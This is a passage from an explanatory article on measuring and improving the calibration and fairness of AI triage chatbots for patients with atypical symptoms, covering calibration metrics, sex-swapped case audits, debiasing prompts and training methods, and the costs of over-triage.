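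The most capable models may cope better. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote their 60 vignettes in a patient's style and asked for a single-letter answer, accuracy was 84%, compared with 82% for the original prompts. Their rewrites were plainer, though, and the team replaced 8 of the first 60 after a clinician found that they changed the content or made the case seem less urgent, a check that real patients' accounts don't get.

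Singh and colleagues halved the gap by having each model rewrite the patient's account in clinical language before answering, which raised accuracy on the patient accounts by 3.9 points. However, 34% of these rewrites included an age that the patient had not given, and half of the invented ages were off by about eight years or more. Such errors could be serious in triage because the prior probability of a stroke or heart attack depends heavily on age.

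## How could calibration on atypical cases be measured?

Most audits so far have scored a tool's advice as right or wrong. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the tool underestimated the patient's risk, or estimated it correctly but set too high a threshold for acting. To tell which happened, researchers need the tool's estimate as a number and the share of patients given that estimate who turned out to be ill.

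A tool is calibrated if the two agree, so that 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk have the disease. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort patients into bins by stated risk, find the gap in each bin between the stated and the actual risk, and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of patients in the bin) × |average stated risk − share who are ill|

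The Brier score is the average of (stated risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a patient who is ill and 0 for one who is well. Lower is better for both measures. The Brier score also reflects how well a tool distinguishes ill patients from well ones, which calibration alone does not measure. A tool that gave everyone the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not help decide whom to send to hospital.

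### How a perfect average can hide the problem

In this invented example, a tool gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk.

| Patients | Number | Ill | Stated risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 900 | 72 | 10% | 8% |
| Atypical | 100 | 28 | 10% | 28% |
| Men | 500 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| Women | 500 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |

The tool overestimates the number of cases among typical patients by 18 and underestimates it among atypical patients by 18, so the overall calibration error is zero. Checking men and women separately doesn't reveal these errors, because each sex has 450 typical patients, of whom 36 are ill, and 50 atypical patients, of whom 14 are ill.

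At any action threshold between 10% and 28%, the tool wrongly keeps all 100 atypical patients at home. Referring them would find 28 cases and lead to 72 needless referrals, or about 2.6 for each case found. A threshold of 15% implies that a missed case is almost six times as bad as a needless referral, so referring all 100 would be justified.

The problem barely affects the Brier score, which is 0.0900 for this tool and 0.0864 for one that correctly assigns a probability of 8% to typical patients and 28% to atypical patients. Someone comparing the two scores might well conclude that the tools perform equally well.

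Hidden errors of this kind seem to be common in language models. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for them in 12 open-weight models on four sets of questions, one of them from medical entrance exams. Their method learns to place questions close together when a model makes similar calibration errors on them, then averages the errors among neighbours, so researchers don't have to name the groups in advance. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and question set, the calibration error in the worst group was at least 6 percentage points higher than the overall error. The worst group in those 18 contained 41% of the questions on average. These figures may not carry over to triage chatbots, because the models had not yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots, and answering exam questions is different from triage.

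The invented tool gives typical and atypical patients the same stated risk, so no adjustment based on that number alone can fix the tool. Someone has to identify the atypical patients by other means.

### What counts as atypical?

Medicine has no agreed definition of an atypical presentation. *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* (Harada, Kawamura and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 studies that linked atypical presentations to diagnostic errors. Only 34 explained how they defined or measured "atypical", and the definitions differed even between studies of the same disease.

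One option is to ask clinicians for a grade. In a Swiss study of 755 patients that Harada and colleagues cite, doctors rated how typical each patient was of the diagnosis they had just made, and a rating of "atypical" was a good predictor that the diagnosis would later change. Harada and colleagues propose sorting a patient's features into four kinds:

- primary features, which every textbook gives, such as chest pain in a heart attack
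- suggestive features, which are not the classic ones but still bring the disease to mind, such as sudden fluid in the lungs
- uncommon features, which doctors know can occur but seldom see, such as throat discomfort in a heart attack
- chameleon features, which are typical of some other disease, such as a sudden change in mental state in a stroke

They intend the scheme for describing cases, not for scoring them.

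Researchers would have to adapt such grades before using them to measure calibration. The working definition in the review includes age, sex and race, which would make a man with textbook anorexia atypical just for being a man. A test for stereotyped priors has to keep the patient's group separate from the symptoms. A grade that compares the patient with the final diagnosis exists only for people who have the disease. That is enough for counting missed cases, but measuring calibration also requires people who are not ill, like 72 of the 100 atypical patients in the invented example. The grade therefore has to be based on what a nurse could record at triage, such as "breathless, no chest pain".

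Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, give a mathematical definition. If x is what the model knows about a case and y is a possible answer, such as a diagnosis, the atypicality of the case is

a(x) = −max over y of log P(x | y)

A case's atypicality is how surprising its symptoms are under the diagnosis that makes them least surprising. P(x | y), the probability of symptoms x given diagnosis y, is usually unknown, so they estimated it from a model's internal representation of its training cases. They also measured the distance to the nearest training cases. For a language model, they used the probability the model assigns to the text.

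The study tested image classifiers, text classifiers, and a small language model that sorted news stories, film reviews and questions. The models were less accurate and less well calibrated on more atypical inputs. At the same confidence level, an image classifier was more overconfident about atypical inputs. The study also proved that logistic regression, a simple statistical model, behaves this way under certain assumptions, and that the effect grows when training data are scarce. None of the language model's tasks was medical.

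The problem with using this definition for triage is that it relies on whichever diagnosis fits best. A woman whose heart attack causes only nausea and stomach discomfort looks like a typical patient with an inflamed stomach, so she would get a low atypicality score. The measure would flag patients with unusual symptoms but miss chameleon cases, which are dangerous but look ordinary.

Calculating the probability of her symptoms given a heart attack would avoid this, but even if that probability were low, the symptoms could still be strong evidence. A symptom that occurs in 2% of people having a heart attack and 0.1% of other patients is rare in both groups but has a likelihood ratio of 20.

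Distance from the training cases and the probability of the text have a different weakness because both can depend on wording. A message with unusual spelling or phrasing is improbable even if the illness is typical. A long message also has a lower total probability than a short one.

A model can also rate how atypical a case is. *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration* (Qin, Liu and Nguyen, 2024) asked four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, to rate how typical each medical exam question was. GPT-3.5's ratings showed no clear relation to its calibration error, so they would not have helped identify the cases where its confidence was wrong.

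Qin and colleagues nevertheless used the ratings to lower the models' stated confidence, and GPT-3.5's calibration error on US licensing exam questions fell from 35 points to 8. But the model was overconfident to begin with, and the formula can only lower confidence, because it multiplies it by a number between 0.37 and 1. Reducing confidence at random might have worked nearly as well. The adjusted confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.53, compared with 0.55 before, on a scale where 0.5 is chance).

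For a triage test, the most practical choice is probably to fix a written rule for each complaint in advance and have clinicians grade the cases it doesn't settle.

### Calibration for many groups at once

Checking one characteristic at a time can still miss an error. Suppose another tool gives each of 1,000 different patients a 10% risk, with the same numbers of men, women, typical and atypical patients as before. Ninety of the 900 typical patients and 10 of the 100 atypical patients are ill, and so are 50 people of each sex. The tool is perfectly calibrated for all four groups. But if eight of the ten ill atypical patients are women, atypical women have a risk of 16% and atypical men a risk of 4%.

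Multicalibration is a stricter standard that would catch this. It requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, including overlapping groups such as women, people over 65, people without chest pain, and women over 65 without chest pain. The paper that introduced the idea, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), proved that for any collection of large groups, some predictor comes close to meeting the standard and is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

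However, the groups have to be large, and there may be too few atypical patients from a small minority to check. Someone also has to choose the groups. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) say in *MCGrad* that practitioners often struggle to specify them by hand, and offer a method that Meta now uses in hundreds of its models. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to scores that predict faults in a language model's answers, such as made-up facts. If "medicine" is one of the groups, those scores are right on average across medical questions, but the error in the first example could still occur unless atypical cases were also a group.

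### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Even a multicalibrated tool can miss a larger share of ill men than of ill women. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with an identity that links four quantities. In terms of triage they are:

- p, the prevalence, or share of the group who are ill
- PPV, the positive predictive value, or share of referred patients who are ill
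- FNR, the false negative rate, or share of ill people whom the tool does not refer
- FPR, the false positive rate, or share of well people whom it does refer

In a group of N people, pN are ill, and the tool refers (1 − FNR) × pN of them. It also refers FPR × (1 − p)N people who are well. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of well to ill people among those referred is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives

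FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different prevalence, their FPRs must differ, unless the tool never refers a well person.

In the invented triage service, 4% of male callers and 12% of female callers have an eating disorder. Suppose that for each sex, 40% of the callers it refers are ill and it misses 20% of the callers who are ill. The identity then gives a false positive rate of 5% for men and 16% for women. To bring the women's rate down to 5% while keeping PPV at 40%, the service would have to miss 76% of the women who are ill.

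Strictly, the identity is about PPV, not calibration. A calibrated tool can have a higher PPV for women than for men if the women it refers tend to have higher scores. But the conflict remains, because *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated tool can equalise only one kind of error between groups, such as the share of ill people missed. Even then, it does no better than an existing tool with some of its predictions randomised. In triage, this could mean giving some women worse advice so that the service misses ill women as often as ill men.

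Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The tool was roughly calibrated for both groups, but it wrongly rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. In court, a high score could mean a harsher penalty, so these errors hurt the group that reoffended more often. In triage, a high score brings care, so ill members of the group in which the disease is rarer are the most likely to miss out on care.

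### One model, two verdicts

The EQUITRIAGE audit by Young and Matthews shows that a model can do well on calibration and still treat the female and male versions of a case differently. DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the female version more than twice as often as to the male version. To measure calibration, Young and Matthews compared the hospital admission rates of women and men whom the model had put at the same level. DeepSeek's largest gap at any level was 1.3 percentage points, which tied for the smallest among the five models.

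Young and Matthews call this a "Chouldechova-style" result but say that it is not an instance of her theorem. Her theorem requires prevalence to differ between groups, and it may not differ here. Each rewritten case keeps the outcome of the real visit it was based on, so men and women had identical admission rates overall if the calculation included both versions of each pair.

A simpler explanation is that calibration is not very sensitive to this kind of bias. For example, 1,000 women might be at a triage level where 58% of patients are admitted. If a model moves 80 of them to a less urgent level, and half of those 80 later need admission, the admission rate among the remaining 920 is 58.7%. The model has under-triaged 80 women, but the calibration figure has changed by less than one percentage point.

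Admission is also a doctor's decision, so a model with the same biases as the doctors could look well calibrated. The calibration gap compares results for women with results for men, not with a stated probability, so it could be zero for a model that was equally wrong about both.

### Getting a probability out of a chatbot

The easiest method is to ask the model for a probability as a number rather than in words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities than people do to expressions of likelihood. A model might therefore call a heart attack "unlikely" at a risk that a patient would want to act on. Neither asking models to explain their answers nor using larger models reliably fixed this.

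A calibration test should ask the model how likely the dangerous disease is. Most research on confidence measures how sure a model is of its chosen answer, which is much less useful for triage. A model that is 80% sure a patient has an inflamed stomach could put the chance of a heart attack anywhere from 0% to 20%.

Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. This works poorly if the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, as GPT-4o did when told to answer A 70% of the time. In Qin and colleagues' tests on licensing exam questions, GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error was 20 points when they measured confidence by agreement among three answers, and 13 points when the model stated its confidence as a number.

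A model's stated probability may not be the one behind its advice. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on four diagnosis tasks, including heart disease and diabetes. They asked GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had the disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflected everything the model had picked up about the patient, also knowing its decision would not help predict who was ill.

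The decision carried extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the amount was mostly small. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. The models' decisions also mostly shifted in the right direction as the stated risk rose. So for strong models, a stated probability is a reasonable but incomplete guide to how the model will act, and a test should also record the advice.

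A model's advice can also be wrong even when its probability estimate is accurate. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that a model may have low confidence in a diagnosis and still commit to it, because its training favoured answering over asking questions. It suggests testing models on pairs of cases, one complete and one with too little information, and recording both the model's confidence and whether it asks for more. This test would suit atypical patients, who often need to be asked one more question.

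### Is stated confidence in medicine calibrated?

Older models were overconfident. When Qin and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence level on licensing exam questions, GPT-3.5 got 53% right with a calibration error of 35 points, and GPT-4 Turbo got 76% right with an error of 13 points.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was instead underconfident on average. It chose the right diagnosis in 93.5% of trials, but its average confidence was only 78.4%. It was generally more confident when it was right, but its confidence was not equally reliable everywhere. A model that is underconfident on average can still be overconfident about atypical cases. In a comparison of GPT models, the newer or stronger ones were not always better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

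*When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the question leaves out clinical information or the correct answer is not among the options. A calibrated model should become much less confident in either case.

All of these tests measure confidence in an answer to a written question. They don't show whether, when a model gives patients a 10% risk of heart attack, 10% of them go on to have one. Written cases can't easily show this, because the researcher decides how many of the patients are ill. In EQUITRIAGE, for example, 16.8% of the cases were at the most urgent level, compared with 5.9% of the emergency visits they came from.

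### A protocol for triage

A proper test would use the records of real patients. Nobody would have to act on the model's advice, so it would put no one at risk. It could run as follows:

1. Take every patient who came in with a given complaint over some period, using only what staff knew at triage.
2. Find out what happened to all of them over the next 30 days or so, including those sent home. Records that leave out missed patients would make a tool that misses them look calibrated.
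3. Have clinicians grade how typical the symptoms are, without knowing the outcome, the patient's sex or race, or the model's answer.
4. Ask the model for the probability of each dangerous disease and, in a separate conversation, for its advice. Repeat both several times, because answers vary between identical runs.
5. Report the results separately for each combination of group and typicality, such as women with atypical symptoms.

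For each combination, the report should compare stated risk with actual risk. It should also give the over-triage rate and the sensitivity at the action threshold, which is the share of ill people whose stated risk is high enough for referral.

Some studies have already measured accuracy on atypical cases. *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* compared an AI symptom checker's suggestions with the final diagnoses of 381 patients at a Japanese hospital. The tool's top ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 45% of all cases, but in fewer than 30% of atypical cases. The study included only patients who were later admitted to the hospital, so it could not measure over-triage or calibration.

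The main obstacle is the number of patients. The standard formula for the number of confirmed cases needed to measure a sensitivity Se to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 246 cases. Dividing by the prevalence gives the total number of patients, so at a prevalence of 10% the test needs about 2,460. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating a blood test, gives slightly higher figures, 264 and 2,640, for the same precision. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* (Malhotra and Indrayan, 2010) provides a chart for finding these numbers.

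The test needs 246 cases in each combination. About 12% of younger women having a heart attack have no chest pain, so finding 246 of them takes about 2,100 younger women with heart attacks. In the study of ten US emergency departments, about 8% of patients with possible heart symptoms were having a heart attack. At that rate, the test would need about 25,000 younger women with possible heart symptoms, and probably more, because heart attacks are less common in younger women. By the same formula, the five women with atypical symptoms in the London audit of symptom checkers give a margin of error of roughly 35 percentage points. To measure a difference in sensitivity between two groups to within 5 points, researchers need 492 cases in each group.

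Calibration can reveal a large error with far fewer patients, because both ill and well patients count towards it. In the first invented example, 28 of 100 atypical patients are ill, which puts their true risk between about 20% and 37%. This range rules out the tool's estimate of 10%.

Researchers could also save effort by using confirmed cases from a national register to measure sensitivity, and a separate random sample of patients with the same complaint to measure calibration and over-triage. The register would have to include patients whose first diagnosis was wrong, because they are the people the test is meant to find.

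## Can models be trained or instructed to stop missing these cases?

The easiest fixes change only the prompt. In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews ran every case through five models with four prompts. One was plain, one left out the patient's name, age and gender, one told the model to ignore demographics, and one asked for step-by-step reasoning. Each cell below shows the model's agreement with the nurse's recorded level (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), followed by its flip rate.

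| Model | Plain prompt | Name, age and gender removed | Told to ignore demographics | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60; 11.7% | 0.58; 0.5% | 0.60; 11.7% | 0.01; 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.46; 9.9% | 0.42; 4.8% | 0.42; 38.1% | 0.27; 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.54; 12.0% | 0.45; 11.9% | 0.51; 11.3% | 0.36; 57.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.50; 12.7% | 0.46; 13.5% | 0.43; 34.3% | 0.37; 46.9% |
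| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.44; 43.8% | 0.21; 63.5% | 0.37; 48.9% | −0.02; 63.9% |

### Hiding the patient's sex and age

Removing name, age and gender nearly eliminated Gemini's flips, but this is almost guaranteed because the two versions of a case become the same text. The agreement figures, which are more informative, fell slightly for Gemini, more for DeepSeek, and by about half for Nemotron. Some of the loss may come from hiding age rather than gender.

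In a further test that removed name and gender but kept age, DeepSeek's ratio of under-triaged women to men fell from 2.15 to 1.25. Young and Matthews conclude that age accounts for some of the remaining bias. However, they compared these blinded cases with originals that still stated the gender, so the 1.25 may only reflect the effect of gender in the originals.

Hiding sex also removes useful information. In the invented triage service, 4% of male callers and 12% of female callers have an eating disorder, and the service refers anyone whose risk is above 10%. If equal numbers of men and women call and the service doesn't know their sex, its prior for everyone is 8%. A man whose symptoms have a likelihood ratio of 2 has a true risk of 7.7%, but the blinded service estimates 15% and refers him. A woman whose symptoms have a neutral ratio of 1 has a true risk of 12%, but the blinded service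 estimates 8% and doesn't refer her. Blinding would still help men if the service had been using the stereotyped prior of 1.2% for them, but it would cause the service to miss some women. Hiding age would probably do more harm, because heart attacks and strokes are much rarer in the young.

Blinding a model to patients' sex can't help a woman whose heart attack causes nausea and breathlessness but no chest pain, because her symptoms are just as unusual when her sex is left out. It could even hurt her slightly. A lack of chest pain is weaker evidence against a heart attack in a younger woman than in a younger man, and a model that isn't given her sex can't adjust for that.

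Another option is to run each patient through the model as a man and as a woman and combine the answers. Young and Matthews describe taking the most common answer, but there isn't one when the two differ. Taking the more urgent answer would have moved about 8% of women and 4% of men to a more urgent level with DeepSeek. No patient would then get less urgent advice because of the gender label, but many of those changes would be noise, and all would add to the department's workload.

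### Telling the model to be fair, or to think first

The fairness instruction was to judge only by clinical severity and ignore demographics. It worked reasonably well for Gemini, whose net tilt against women fell from 1.7% of pairs to 0.6% with no loss of agreement. It had almost no effect on DeepSeek. GPT-4.1-Nano's tilt shifted from 0.5% against women to 4.2% against men, and its flip rate nearly quadrupled. Young and Matthews suggest that such instructions can draw attention to the details they are meant to suppress.

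Mardian and Liu (2026) provide better evidence for that explanation in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*. They gave 47 models 500 medical exam questions and added one sentence asking for attention to equity. The share of answers that introduced a race, income level or other patient characteristic not stated in the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. A neutral sentence of similar length had a far smaller effect. One question described a 40-year-old woman with a painless swelling in her neck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis, but with the equity sentence it considered disease rates in Black and Hispanic women and changed its diagnosis to Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

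Most of the additions were harmless remarks about populations. According to the model that graded the answers, the added details changed the chosen option in 2.4% of responses, nearly always to a wrong one. Overall accuracy fell only 0.8 points, from 72.8% to 72.0%, so either the sentence also improved some answers or the grading model overcounted the errors caused by the additions.

Step-by-step reasoning did worst in EQUITRIAGE, lowering agreement with the nurses in all five models and raising the flip rate in four. DeepSeek's ratio improved from 2.15 to 1.35, but its flips increased so much that its net tilt against women nearly doubled, from 4.4% of pairs to 8.6%. Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1, the most urgent, compared with 1.6% under the plain prompt.

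Young and Matthews think the models treated every risk factor they listed as a reason for more urgency. That is plausible, but a jump from 1.6% to 93% is extreme enough to suggest that the software misread the answers, for example by taking the "1." of a numbered first step as the triage level. All five models were prompted to reason but not specifically trained to, and models trained to reason may behave differently.

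### Setting the urgency before naming the disease

If a model settles on a likely diagnosis and then gives the urgency that usually goes with it, one remedy is to have it set the urgency before naming the most likely cause. The model would list the dangerous conditions that could cause the complaint, estimate the probability of each and the harm of delay, and base the urgency on the total risk.

The order of the parts of an answer could matter because what a language model has already written influences what it writes next. Wong asked for the diagnosis first, then severity, urgency and action, with the reasoning last. If the models kept to that order, they wrote the diagnosis before giving any advice. Rerunning the same headache cases with the action first would be a simple test of diagnostic substitution. Wong recommends separating urgency from diagnosis but did not test it.

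This design has to include probabilities. Almost any headache could be a tumour, so a model that lists dangers without considering how likely each one is will send nearly everyone to hospital, as Gemini may have done when it reasoned step by step. Stereotypes can still distort those probabilities. Putting urgency first stops the most likely diagnosis from deciding the advice, but it doesn't correct a false belief about who gets heart attacks.

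### Asking one more question

Follow-up questions can help even when the prior is accurate. In the invented service, the man whose symptoms have a ratio of 2 has a 7.7% risk, so the service does not refer him. Suppose it asks whether he makes himself vomit, and 40% of ill men and 4% of well men say yes. A yes raises his risk to 45%, and a no lowers it to 5%. Among 1,000 such men, the service would now refer 68, of whom 31 are ill. If a missed case counts as nine units of harm and a needless referral as one, total harm falls from 693 units to about 450.

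A question is worth asking when at least one possible answer would change the advice. The advice also has to account for how reliable a "no" is. The man in Spain denied vomiting for months, and a model that took his denial as proof would have repeated his doctors' mistake with the questionnaires.

Wong's idea that follow-up questions would narrow the gap between men and women is also untested, because the experiment required a complete answer in one turn.

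### Adding the patients the model hasn't seen

Standard training minimises the average error over all patients:

average loss = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here f(xᵢ) is the risk the model gives patient i, yᵢ is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the difference between f(xᵢ) and yᵢ. Every patient counts equally, so if one patient in ten is atypical, a model can do well on average while doing badly on the atypical patients.

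The obvious remedy is to add atypical patients with confirmed diagnoses to the training data. The diagnoses must be confirmed because a model trained on records that list missed heart attacks as indigestion will learn the same mistake. The new data must also include healthy people with the same symptoms, or the model will learn that breathlessness without chest pain always means a heart attack.

Ordinary triage records don't meet this standard, though training on them can have other benefits. Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 cases labelled with the urgency levels nurses had assigned, plus 245 cases written by experts. Adding a phrase about the patient's circumstances then changed 5.3% of the model's answers, down from 16.0% before training. Oddly, the trained model still chose a less urgent level in 7.7% of cases when the phrase mentioned private insurance, and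 in 10.5% when it mentioned arrival during a busy night or weekend.

The trained model was also more stable on a second set of 245 handbook-style cases. Its training data included the same number of expert-written cases of this kind, so the second set may not be independent. The audit didn't vary the patient's sex, and a model trained on nurses' triage levels could learn any bias the nurses had. Guerra-Adames and colleagues relied on this when they used such a model in Bordeaux.

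### Why copying rare cases inflates the risk

When there are too few atypical cases, developers may copy the ones they have. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) explains that rebalancing medical data this way is tempting because a model that calls everyone well can look very accurate when a disease is rare. But copying ill patients changes the prior the model learns, meaning its estimate of how common the disease is.

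In the earlier invented group of 1,000 patients, 28 of the 100 atypical patients and 72 of the 900 typical patients are ill. If a developer repeats each ill atypical patient ten times, the training data contain 280 ill and 72 well atypical patients, and the model gives atypical patients an average risk of 80% instead of 28%. An atypical patient with a true risk of 2% gets a stated risk of 17%, which leads to a needless referral if the threshold is 15%.

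Copying doesn't change which symptoms ill people have, so it leaves the likelihood ratio alone. The model's odds are the training prior odds times the likelihood ratio, and the true odds are the true prior odds times the same ratio. Therefore

true odds = model's odds × (true prior odds / training prior odds)

For the atypical patients, the true prior odds are 28/72 and the training prior odds are 280/72, so the correction divides the model's odds by ten. This lowers a predicted risk of 80% to 28%, and one of 17% to 2%.

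The correction has to use the prior odds of the group whose cases the developer copied. The training set now has 352 ill patients and 900 well ones, while the real population has 100 and 900. A correction based on those totals would multiply everyone's odds by 0.28. Atypical patients would then get an average predicted risk of 52%, which is still far too high, and typical patients would get 2.4% when their true risk is 8%.

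Conventional risk models built on tables of patient data show this inflation. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes work by Yang and colleagues, who built 1,566 prediction models from four health databases. Rebalancing the data by copying rare cases or discarding common ones generally didn't make the models better at telling ill patients from well ones, and it led them to overestimate risk. The review also covers a study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, in which rebalancing improved the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms only as much as moving the threshold did. That makes sense because copies add no new information, unlike data from new atypical patients.

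Artificial cases are harder to correct for. SMOTE, the method in the review's title, blends real cases into new ones, which changes the symptoms as well as the prior. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that a prior correction repaired the damage from discarding common cases but not from SMOTE. Fitting the model's predicted risks to real outcomes afterwards cut the calibration error by up to 66%, though the review cites other work where such recalibration sometimes failed. Atypical cases written by a language model probably have the same problem, since their mix of symptoms may not match that of any real group of patients.

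The correction also depends on how accurately the developer estimates the true prior. An estimate based on past diagnoses will reintroduce the effect of every case that doctors missed.

### Rewarding the same answer for different patients

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, trained models on counterfactual questions directly. They started with about 1,500 clinical questions. A second model, the teacher, answered each question without any patient characteristics. They then added a random race and gender to the question and had the model in training answer it twice. The answer closer in meaning to the teacher's was the winner, and training made winners more likely by minimising

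loss = −log σ( (β/|w|) log π(w | x) − (β/|l|) log π(l | x) − γ )

In this formula, π(w | x) and π(l | x) are the probabilities the model gives to the winning and losing answers to question x, and |w| and |l| are their lengths. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The model should give the winner a higher probability per word than the loser, by at least the margin γ.

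The method reduced differences between groups in pain treatment and in referrals for specialists and scans in all four small models that Poulain and colleagues tested. It also removed the statistically significant differences in a triage-based task, in which models rated their agreement with statements about a patient. Accuracy on 500 biomedical questions didn't fall much. The method worked nearly as well when the untrained model served as its own teacher. EquityGuard, a related framework that Aljohani and colleagues describe, trains models to be less affected by added social facts when they match patients to clinical trials or answer medical questions.

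This training has the same weakness as blinding, because the teacher isn't given the patient's sex or age. If the teacher misses heart attacks without chest pain, the model in training learns to miss them equally in men and women. The winning answer is the one closer to what the teacher wrote, and Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't necessarily fairer or more accurate than the losing one.

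### Putting the worst-served group first

A different objective looks only at the group with the highest loss:

choose the model that minimises the maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g)

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested several versions of this on the records of 212,140 patients at Stanford and of intensive care patients from two other databases. Their models predicted death in hospital, long stays and readmission. The team also tried training a separate model for each group and giving every group equal weight. With few exceptions, no method did better than standard training for any group. One exception was that equal weighting improved calibration for Black patients when the model predicted deaths.

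Part of the problem may be that the group with the highest loss isn't always the one the model serves worst. At Stanford, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. Loss mostly followed the death rate, so it was higher in older patients partly because their outcomes were harder to predict. Adjusting for this didn't produce consistent gains either. Atypical patients are also inherently harder to diagnose, and training with an objective like this could focus on cases that no model could get right from the information given. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data on the group, or recording facts that make the outcome easier to predict, which in triage means asking better questions.

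A more recent method had better results, but on medical images. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each case and training favours those that score above the average for that case. They multiplied the training signal for each group by

weight = 1 / (√(number of cases in the group) × average score in the group)

with a similar factor for each type of image. Small groups and groups with many wrong answers therefore count for more. If one group is 100 times larger than another and the model does equally well on both, the small group's share of the training signal rises from about 1% to 9%.

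In one model, this method nearly halved the gap between age and sex groups in the share of true findings caught, from 10.4 points to 5.5. In the other main model, the gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.7. Accuracy rose in both. When the method had to identify the groups without age or sex data, the second model's gap grew to 11.6 points.

The method can strengthen learning from cases the model sometimes gets right, but not from an atypical case it always misses. If all the answers to a case are wrong, they all score zero, none is above average, and the signal is zero no matter how large the weight.

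### Correcting the risk after training

Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust its probabilities according to how atypical the case is. With only two possible outcomes, ill or well, their formula becomes

new log-odds = φ(a) × model's log-odds + S

where a is the atypicality of the case, φ is a simple curve fitted to cases with known outcomes, and S is a constant. The more atypical the case, the smaller φ usually is, and the less the model's own estimate counts.

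This could correct the invented tool that gave everyone a 10% risk when the true figures were 8% for typical patients and 28% for atypical ones. With S at −0.24, a φ of 1 for typical patients and 0.32 for atypical patients gives the right risk for both. The same φ would also lower an atypical patient's stated risk of 90% to 61%, which is right only if the model is overconfident about high risks as well as low ones.

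In a test on photographs of skin conditions, the method improved accuracy and calibration for every range of skin tones without using skin tone as an input. Its accuracy was 69% in the worst group, compared with 63% in the best group under the two simpler corrections. The method also made the small language model from the earlier tests more accurate and better calibrated. Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't test it on triage, where it would depend on an atypicality score that can identify heart attacks resembling indigestion.

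### What does more caution cost?

Lowering the referral threshold only for patients whose risk the tool underestimates gets most of the benefit of lowering it for everyone, with far fewer needless referrals. In the invented group of 1,000, a tool that gives everyone a 10% risk would refer everyone if the threshold were lowered for all patients. Each case found would then come with 11.5 needless referrals among typical patients, compared with 2.6 among atypical ones. If a missed case is about six times as bad as a needless referral, only the atypical patients are worth referring.

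Much of the harm from over-triage falls on other patients. In the Boston emergency department behind EQUITRIAGE, 5.9% of visits were at level 1. If a model put 93% of that department's patients at level 1, each one who needed immediate help would be in a queue with about 15 others, and triage would no longer separate the most urgent patients from the rest. Overly cautious advice to the public can also fail, because people who repeatedly go to hospital unnecessarily may stop following it.

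For a single patient with a possible heart attack, a needless trip still does much less harm than a missed diagnosis. The case for accepting some over-triage is therefore strong when the danger is high and a quick test can confirm or rule out the condition, but weaker for complaints that are common, usually harmless, and slow to investigate.

### Would equal answers erase real differences?

Training a model to give identical answers to men and women would be a mistake where their risks differ. Poulain and colleagues accept this and advise removing questions whose answers should depend on the patient's characteristics. That works for pregnancy, but it also removes questions about complaints such as chest pain and headache, where a stereotyped prior does the most harm.

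Aljohani and colleagues ran positive controls to check whether training had taught their model to ignore everything someone adds. When they added severe pain to the cases, the trained model chose a more urgent level in 90% of them, compared with 64% before training. The model clearly still responded to added symptoms like this one, but the test doesn't show whether it still uses age or sex where it should.

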